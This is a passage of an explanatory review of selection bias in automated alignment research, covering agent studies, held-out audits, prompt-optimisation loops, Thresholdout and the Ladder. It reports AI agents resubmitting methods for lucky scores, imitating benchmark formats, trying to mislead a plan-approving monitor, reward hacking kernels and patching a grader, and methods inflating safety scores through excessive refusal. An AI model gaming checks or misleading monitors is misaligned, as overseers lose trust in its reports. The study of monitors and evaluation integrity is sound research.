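Since the agents had optimised the score on the chat test set, the 0.97 is weaker evidence than results on data they hadn't used. The researchers applied two of the agents' best chat methods to the mathematics and coding tasks. The first reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers kept the methods fixed but allowed their settings to be tuned. If test scores guided that tuning, these figures are a little too high.

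Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would also have failed.

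Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a useful signal from the production model. The method relies on the strong model's own preferences between answers, and these were too weak to correct the labels. They conclude that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets.

### Ten failures and four kinds of measurement

The second experiment, from August 2026, separated its measurements more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to reduce it in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

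In every attempt, the agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. A monitor then read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data, or training data written by the agent or a larger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it to a separate evaluator, which refused any method the monitors hadn't approved.

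Agents that submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions can't recover labels the way the April agents did, because they never see the test questions and so can't change their answer to just one of them.

The hidden data also belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it. But the agents could search the web, and most of the benchmarks are public. File permissions wouldn't stop an agent from downloading published questions and training on them, so preventing that depended on the code monitor.

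The study used four kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | What the agents saw | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | Their names and the scores | Rank on the leaderboard |
| Three capability benchmarks | A pass or fail verdict | Whether a method was eligible |
| One hidden safety benchmark | No scores or questions | Which leading method went on to further tests |
| Petri audit | Nothing | Nothing |

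Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents knew that a hidden benchmark existed. The main text says the briefing never mentioned one, but an appendix lists a note about it. The note wouldn't reveal any questions, though it might encourage agents to look for more general methods.

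### Why the agents had several targets

For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

They ranked methods by the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting only the easiest one.

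To test whether this mattered, the researchers also ran agents with a single target benchmark. On prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the target benchmark. It closed 2.0% on one benchmark it had never been scored against and −11.9% on another, meaning the model got worse there.

The same happened with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and all three improved on the one they optimised. On the benchmarks they hadn't seen, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents could also raise the score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap,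 compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

Someone who had only the target benchmark would not have seen these failures. Using several targets helps, but they aren't always very different from each other. For deception, all three came from one benchmark, MASK. The hidden benchmarks also vary in how much they differ from the targets. For power seeking, the hidden test used other games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for, while for deception it came from a separate benchmark.

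### Choosing which methods to report

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Nobody had used that benchmark to choose these methods, so this is good evidence that the improvements carried over to new questions. It doesn't show that the top methods were the best ones, because they were compared only with the original model.

For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure and kept the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark. They therefore call the benchmark a validation set for those tests and treat Petri as the test, since they didn't use Petri to select anything.

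Choosing among a few methods adds little bias. The top scorer among three equally good methods will, on average, score about 0.85 standard errors above its true accuracy, or 3 percentage points on a 200-question benchmark with accuracy near 50%. But the researchers couldn't have known in advance that the bias would be so small, and scoring the chosen method with Petri avoids the need to estimate it.

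The test on larger models is less independent. The researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and measured the results on the same hidden benchmark. A method that had won because it happened to suit those questions could have had the same advantage on the larger models. The researchers also ran Petri on these models, which is a better test.

Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. The chosen methods lowered models' scores for almost every failure and conversation length. For two of the failures, the researchers also audited methods that ranked lower on the leaderboard.

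| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top of the leaderboard | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved most of the improvement. On deception, the winner did no better than a method near the median, and the two scores were within each other's margin of error. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that Petri also detects, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right, or whether progress had really stopped.

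A further experiment shows more clearly why the untouched audit, Petri, was useful. The researchers repeated the sycophancy search but let agents train only methods that a judge considered surprising. The winner scored higher on the optimised benchmarks than the ordinary search's winner but did worse on Petri, where it was only slightly better than the original model. Choosing by the optimised score would have kept the method that did worse on Petri. For power seeking, the surprising method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was much safer on Petri.

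### The best of 150 attempts

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

But each human idea got one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection makes the agents' figure too high, and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value, or about 8 points if the standard error is 3 points. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and are scored on the same questions.

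How people present the comparison can matter more than the noise. In a chart with its short account of the study, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap that agents closed with the 20% that people closed. The 85% averages the best results from several searches, while the 20% averages all the human ideas. According to the same account, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Depending on whether this 20% is a relative difference or percentage points, and which agent score it refers to, the best human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap.

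The agents seem to have found better methods, but the experiment doesn't show that they have better ideas than people, because only the agents could test and revise each idea. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of attempts and score the winning methods on new questions.

### What the capability check let through

A method had to keep the model's general abilities intact. The researchers tested this with 300 questions from MMLU (academic knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on any of these benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's interval.

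With so few questions, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. The chosen method for reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K. On IFEval, all ten chosen methods scored below the original models, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if a fall were as likely as a rise, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

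Noise in a check can also affect which method is selected. In two further experiments, agents worked for a week on larger models, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests too often. On GLM-4-32B, the winner's measured refusal rating was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but it passed because the lower end of its confidence interval just reached the limit. On Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the winner measured 1.015 against a limit of 1.005 and passed by a margin of 0.001, also because of its confidence interval.

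Both winners therefore probably refuse slightly too much. Since refusing more also raises the safety score, the highest-scoring method that passes is likely to have a true refusal rate near or above the limit and a measured rate that was low by chance. Measuring refusal again on new conversations would correct this.

### When the audit becomes the target

In those two experiments, the agents optimised the Petri score directly. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same when Chen and colleagues asked it to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

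This is the most relevant experiment for developers who want current models to help align their successors, but its main result is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models, because the 65% comes from the same audit that guided the search and picked the winner. Noise among 50 candidates can't explain most of such a large improvement. The greater risk is that the agent learned what Petri's auditor and judge respond to, and more Petri conversations wouldn't reveal that. The single-target experiments show how large this problem can be, although Petri covers many more situations than one benchmark.

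The researchers used Petri here because one audit rates all ten failures from the same conversations, whereas separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations for each attempt. They could have kept this advantage and still had a held-out test by running a few of the public benchmarks on the winner at the end, provided they hadn't used those benchmarks to choose it.

### Cheating in 1,601 records

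Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. A language model divided each record into chunks and rated them for suspicion, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. Some belonged to more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.
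- In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans.

Only one of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. None became a method the researchers reported.

Excluding resubmissions doesn't remove the bias they create. An agent that submits ten nearly identical methods is doing ordinary research, but it benefits from luck almost as much as an agent that submits the same method ten times. The rule against resubmission is still worthwhile because it stops agents from wasting the budget on repeats that can improve a score only by luck.

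The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that the monitor found. HackBench, a benchmark for such monitors, gives some idea of how hard cheating is to find. For the benchmark, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, all containing reward hacks. One of the 13 research tasks was based on the April weak-to-strong experiment. In 41 records, the agents had hacked on their own. In the other 128, the researchers had inserted hacks into honest work and edited the later outputs to match.

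The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one command is part of a hack. A monitor has to list the exact commands that are part of a hack, and the benchmark scores the list by F1. A monitor that lists three commands, including the only hacking one, gets an F1 of 50%. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 64.9%.

The August monitor only had to decide whether a record contained cheating, which is easier than finding the command, so this result doesn't mean that it missed a third of the cheating. HackBench has no honest records, so it can't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest one. Li and colleagues used a language model to find candidates for the natural hacks, so the hardest ones to spot may be missing.

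If the August monitor found only half the cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5%. The main results depend more on whether any of the ten chosen methods involved a hack that the monitor missed. People could read those ten records closely, even if they couldn't read all 1,601. Anthropic expects the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

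### The objection that nobody measures alignment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because that would mean putting it in situations where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. On their view, researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. This would be true even if the benchmarks were perfectly separated. In these terms, Petri is a proxy that the agents didn't optimise in the main experiments, and there is no ground-truth measure of alignment.

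Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that human judgement about these proxies has systematic flaws. They don't assume that the agents are trying to sabotage the research, but training agents to produce work that people approve of removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the remaining mistakes, whereas here a developer might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

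Chen and colleagues reply that their problem is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines this. The paper's wording is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of them. The paper's title also omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

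The choice of benchmarks is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. For deception, the researchers deliberately tested only whether a model lies under pressure. They treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, so a model could pass the optimised benchmarks, the hidden benchmark and the audit and still lie when told to.

The objection is easier to answer for some failures than for others. Developers can observe sycophancy in everyday use and correct it if a benchmark has misled them, but they can't safely wait to observe a rare attempt to seize power. Chen and colleagues accept that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare.

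Bowkis and colleagues also warn against counting related results as separate evidence, since ten tests that all miss the same problem may provide no more evidence than one.

In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating, and ran and judged the audits. Keeping Petri out of selection protects its scores from selection bias, but not from mistakes these models share. A judge from another developer could rescore the saved Petri conversations, without any new training, to show how much the results depend on Claude's judgement.

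## Search loops that reuse one scoring set

The agents in Anthropic's April experiment could test as many ideas as they liked on the same questions. Many self-improving systems also reuse a fixed set of tasks. They change a prompt or program, score the new version on those tasks, and keep it if it beats the old one. Even with perfect marking and honest agents, the surviving version's score will be too high, for the same reason as in the twenty-checkpoint example. A loop also selects versions many times using the same tasks, so the errors can build up.

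### Eighty rewrites of one instruction

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how large the overstatement gets. Their loop improves an instruction that a language model follows, starting from one sentence such as "Classify the question." In each generation, a model reads the current instruction and four examples where that instruction led to wrong answers, then writes four new versions. The loop scores the new versions on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. After 20 generations, it has tried up to 80 rewrites on the same items.

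The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang used selection sets of 16, 64 or 256 items. They also scored the instructions on 600 items held out from selection. They scored both sets against the same kind of answer key, so the experiment measures selection bias without any reward hacking.

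The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The gap is the final instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the rise in held-out accuracy since the start.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
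| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Banking77 is the clearest warning. With 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

### Where the overstatement comes from

Suppose the true effects of the rewrites in one generation have a standard deviation of $s$, and the measurement noise specific to each rewrite has a standard deviation of $e$. If both are normally distributed, the best-looking of $K$ rewrites appears better than it is by an average of

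$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four. If $s$ is 2 points and $e$ is 5.6 points, which is realistic for 16 items, the overstatement is 5.4 points. With 256 items, $e$ falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.8.

The loop adds to this bias when it decides whether to keep the rewrite, because a harmful rewrite is kept only when noise raises its score enough. A rewrite that is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise will pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured effect will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations. This matters because most rewrites were harmful. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

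The lucky score then stays with the instruction. In the 16-item loops, the inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 points over the last ten. A lucky score is also harder to beat, so it can keep the loop from accepting later rewrites, whether they are harmful or real improvements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, though they didn't isolate it as a cause.

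Lock-in could explain why drawing new selection items every generation didn't help in the one setting tested. With 64 fresh items per generation, three runs accepted a total of 33 rewrites, compared with 16 when the items were reused, and the average real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Each comparison was fairer, but the loop had more chances to accept a bad rewrite. With three runs per condition, this is only suggestive.

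### Planned and exploratory tests

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before starting the main study of 336 runs. The results were mixed:

- Larger selection sets reduced the gap significantly in three of the four settings. Banking77 narrowly missed (p = 0.058).
- Larger sets increased the real gain significantly on both TREC settings, but not on GSM8K.
- Earlier exploratory runs had made the model worse on Banking77. The planned runs did not reproduce that loss.
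- The remaining two hypotheses were about stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and neither rule beat the simple one.

The evidence from a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, is weaker. Hu and Tang started it with a competent instruction because a one-sentence instruction is unusually easy to improve. In the four planned runs per task, the reported gains for loops with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. In the planned comparison, the gap between reported and real gains did not differ significantly between 16 and 256 items on either task (p = 0.12 and 0.69).

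After seeing these results, they added four more runs per task. Combining both batches gives p-values of 0.010 and 0.033. But they chose how to combine the batches after seeing both sets of results, so they treat these p-values as exploratory.

### Stricter acceptance rules

The simple rule, which Hu and Tang call greedy, accepts the best rewrite if its measured gain is above zero. They compared it with three alternatives:

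- **McNemar's test** looks only at items where the new and old instructions disagree, and accepts the rewrite if it wins so many of them that chance is an unlikely explanation. At the 5% level, five wins and no losses are enough, but four wins and no losses are not.
- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
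- **The Bayes gate** shrinks each measured gain towards the effect that rewrites typically had in a pilot study, and accepts the rewrite if the result is still positive.

The next table shows how much better or worse each rule did than greedy acceptance over whole runs with 16 items, in points of held-out accuracy. The last two entries for McNemar's test are calculated from the reported averages.

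| Rule | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | −7.4 | −12.3 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Select-then-confirm | +2.1 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Bayes gate | −1.3 | −2.5 | +1.1 | −5.7 |

McNemar's test accepted only three rewrites across these 32 runs. That prevented harm on Banking77, where there was little to gain, but missed most of the possible improvement on TREC.

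In an exploratory test of single decisions on fresh items, the Bayes gate had beaten greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted 8% of rewrites instead of 44%. The rewrites it accepted were harmful just as often as those accepted greedily. Its pilot data came from runs in which Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items, and a developer might not have such data. Even with this oracle information leaking into the selection rule, the gate didn't improve whole runs.

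A larger selection set isn't always the best use of an evaluation budget. GEPA, a prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of candidates, can try many more candidates if each takes fewer evaluations to score. Hu and Tang compared selection sets of different sizes on TREC after the same number of evaluations.

| GEPA on TREC | Candidates in the pool | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 items | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
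| 256 items | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

The final prompts were about equally good, but the reported gains made the smaller set look far more effective. With another optimiser, MIPROv2, the larger set nearly doubled the real gain on TREC, from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

Reporting the gain accurately is much easier than choosing better rewrites. Hu and Tang recommend keeping some items out of the loop and scoring only the first and latest instructions on them. With 64 held-out items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses. Scoring this way removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points.

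### One choice among many attempts

Choosing just once from a large pool can yield a bad solution. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had language-model agents write programs that find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The proxy score came from a benchmark of 15 proteins, and the truer score came from 53 proteins and real stretches of the human genome.

Some agents revised their program over many rounds. In one run, the true score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept raising the proxy score. To test whether iteration caused the drop, Smith also collected independent attempts, each by a fresh agent that never saw the others' work, and simulated picking the one with the highest proxy score.

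In a pool of 114 attempts, the true score of the chosen program fell as the number of attempts to choose from grew. So picking the highest proxy score can be enough to cause the failure, even without repeated revision.

The evidence depends on one program, though. It did very badly on the real genome but had the highest proxy score in the pool, so the selection rule picked it whenever the sample included it. A random sample of 15 attempts includes it only about one time in eight, but a much larger sample probably includes it. In a second pool, which had no such program, choosing from more attempts never made the result worse. The experiment shows that selection alone can cause the failure, but not how often it does.

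Smith also concludes that the loops and the independent attempts were equally good, because their best true scores were almost the same, 0.877 and 0.876. But those two programs were chosen by true score from about 200 on each side, and a developer with only the proxy would have had trouble finding them. The independent attempt with the best true score had a proxy score of 0.802, well below the pool's maximum of 0.869.

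Two agents that were supposed to be working independently read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of an archived winner. Smith discarded all 36 runs made while this leak was open.

### Different scores for the inner and outer loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In the inner loop, the agent works on tasks such as training a model and sees a public score for each attempt. It then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. The outer loop keeps a rewritten agent only if its average private grade beats the best so far.

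This separation stops the inner agent from tuning its solutions to the score used to decide whether to keep the agent. About a quarter of the rejected agents had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that selected by that score could have kept them.

In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. That figure has the same problem as a selection score in Hu and Tang's loops, because the private data was used to choose the winner. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four other benchmarks, where the final agent matched or beat one that their company had developed over two years.

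They also measured reward hacking on a kind of task the loop had never used, writing faster code for graphics processors. Each test paired a piece of code (a kernel) with a model whose training could use it. The agent saw only how fast the kernel ran on its own. A result counted as a hack if the kernel ran more than 2% faster alone but crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup there.

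| Agent | Hacking rate on 38 pairs |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| Final | 32% |
| Built by people | 39% |

The paper gives no margins of error. If the pairs were independent, the fall from 55% to 32% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 45 percentage points. The final agent leads the human-built one by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. Like the Kernel-Bench test in the earlier version of SpecBench, this test can count legitimate improvements as hacks.

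Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to know which rewrites reduced the hacking. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts, which tells the model that a private score will decide and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. They also tried using an improved agent to run the outer loop, but the result was, by their account, inconclusive, so they don't claim that the agent had become better at improving agents.

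The experiment also doesn't show that separating the scores caused the fall in hacking, because no comparison run selected agents by their public scores. And the separation wasn't complete. One task's private scoring script crashed on every case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was useful, but an agent that can patch its grader might also be able to exploit it.

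*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) uses the private score more cautiously. When its agents search for a solution, it selects the winner by public score and uses the private score only for reporting. When a program can check the answer exactly, though, the same checker produces both scores, so the private one adds little.

When Ganesan's system edits its own prompts and tools, the private tasks do affect which edits it keeps. The system rejects an edit if performance on either the public or the private tasks falls by more than 0.03, a margin that allows for noise. It also sends any edit that gains more than 0.3 to a person, which is a sensible precaution against hacks. But several small losses could each stay within the 0.03 limit and still add up. The only edit of this kind to reach the test failed because it cost too much, so there is little evidence of how well the rule works.

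### Thresholdout

A program could control what developers learn from a held-out set, rather than relying on them to leave it alone. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed such a program, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It has access to a training set and a holdout set, and the analyst can see only the training set. The analyst asks it for averages, such as a classifier's accuracy, and can base each question on the earlier answers.

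Someone first sets a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. Thresholdout then works as follows:

1. Add random noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, calculate the average on both sets.
3. Add fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the working threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than the result, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise of scale $\sigma$. Take one from the budget and draw new noise for the working threshold.
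5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. Here is an invented run with a threshold of 5 points, a noise level of 0.5 points and a budget of 2.

| Question | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 62.0 | 2 |
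| 2 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 66.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 61.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 61.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 68.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 62.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 61.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 75.0 | 62.5 | – | – | None | 0 |

When the analyst gets back the training average, they learn only that the holdout average is close to it. Because of the noise, no single holdout item affects the answers much, so the analyst can't fit a model to particular items. But answers can be wrong by about the size of the threshold, as with question 2.

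To show the danger of an unprotected holdout, the researchers generated data in which the attributes had no relation to the labels. Each of 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and half of the examples went into the holdout. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored about 63% accuracy on the holdout, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

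A short calculation explains the 63%. If the analyst requires each correlation to be at least one standard error, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes will pass by chance. On the holdout, each contributes about 0.015 towards the correct label on average. Together, the 500 contribute 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

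With a threshold of 0.04 and a noise level of 0.01, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. The correlations in the two halves usually differed by less than 0.04, so Thresholdout mostly returned the training value, and the analyst could no longer tell which chance correlations also appeared in the holdout. But the finished classifier did so much better on the training data than on the holdout that Thresholdout revealed the holdout score.

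Only questions that expose a large difference count against the budget. The researchers prove that the required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and at most in proportion to the budget. An analyst can therefore ask very many questions if few of them involve overfitting.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*. It needs no training set, no random noise and no query budget. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, and the leaderboard follows three rules:

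1. Score each new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If the score beats the posted score by more than $\eta$, post the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, show the old posted score again.

The first submission always gets a posted score. In this invented example, the step is 5 points.

| Submission | Hidden accuracy | Score needed | Posted score |
|---|---|---|---|
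| 1 | 61.3 | Any | 60 |
| 2 | 63.8 | Above 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 66.4 | Above 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 69.6 | Above 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 70.8 | Above 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 58.0 | Above 75 | 70 |

A participant can submit as often as they like, but a 5-point step allows at most 21 different posted scores between 0 and 100. After most submissions, the participant learns only that the new entry wasn't a clear improvement.

The Ladder protects against an attack that works well on ordinary leaderboards. Suppose there are 256 hidden yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits 100 sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote will score about 64% on the hidden labels, even though it can't predict new ones better than chance. On a Ladder with a 5-point step, the posted score would typically go from 50% to 55% and then stay there. The attacker couldn't tell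 which of the other sets were better than average, so the vote wouldn't work. But the posted 55% is still 5 points higher than the attacker's expected accuracy on new labels, because the Ladder doesn't correct for luck in the best single submission.

The step is hard to choose in practice, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step. In that version, a new submission has to beat the posted score by at least one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

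### Rare hacks, small sets and faulty oracles

Both methods suit a developer who has a large set of labelled items and wants to know roughly how good the best version is. But reward hacking studies often have only a few hundred oracle labels and hacks that appear in a small share of answers.

On sets that small, the mathematical guarantees are nearly empty. The Ladder's error bound is proportional to

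$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels. With 80 submissions and 256 labels, and taking the unknown constant as 1, the bound is 34 percentage points. For Thresholdout, a guarantee of 10-point accuracy on 100 questions would take about 760 holdout items under the same assumption, even with a budget of one. The methods may do better than these worst-case bounds in practice, but a developer couldn't rely on it.

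Hu and Tang tested neither method, though their greedy loops with 16 items resembled a Ladder. Each item was worth 6.25 points, so the score could rise only in steps of at least that size, and the model writing the rewrites saw no scores. The final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high. A larger minimum step would block more rewrites that score well by chance, but would probably also reject real improvements, as McNemar's test did on TREC.

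Rare hacks make the problem worse. If the hacking rate is 2%, 400 answers contain about eight hacks, and the standard error is 0.7 points. Telling a rate of 2% from 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,200 answers from each model. A Ladder with a 5-point step could never show a drop from 2% to 1%, while one with a half-point step would often post changes that are only noise. Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points would usually miss a rise in hacking from zero to 3% that occurred on the holdout but not on the training set.

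The Ladder is also poor at detecting declines because it reports only new best scores. If a model's true score collapses, the leaderboard keeps showing the old best.

Thresholdout would work better as an alarm if a developer used the proxy score as the training average and the oracle score as the holdout average. The guarantee would still hold because it doesn't depend on where the training average comes from. If the proxy scores of three checkpoints were 70, 80 and 90 and their oracle scores were 69, 78 and 60, Thresholdout with a 5-point threshold would probably return 70, 80 and about 60. The developer would learn almost nothing from the oracle until the gap between the two scores became large. Once hacking starts, though, every later checkpoint is likely to exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. The method would therefore suit a developer who plans to stop after one or two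 alarms, but not one who wants to follow the hacking rate to the end of training.

Thresholdout and the Ladder can't correct a wrong oracle, because both estimate the average score that the oracle would give over all possible items. Suppose a judge catches every hack that edits a test but only half of those that pad the answer. If a search loop replaces the test edits with padding, the measured hacking rate halves and the true rate stays the same. This would look like a real improvement under either method, and also on a fresh set of items scored by the same judge.

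The judge's random mistakes also matter more when hacks are rare, because most flags can then be false, as with Akter and colleagues' detectors at a hacking rate of 2%. A loop that lowers the measured rate may mostly be learning to avoid false alarms. To find out, a person or a more accurate judge would have to recheck the flagged answers and a sample of those the judge passed.
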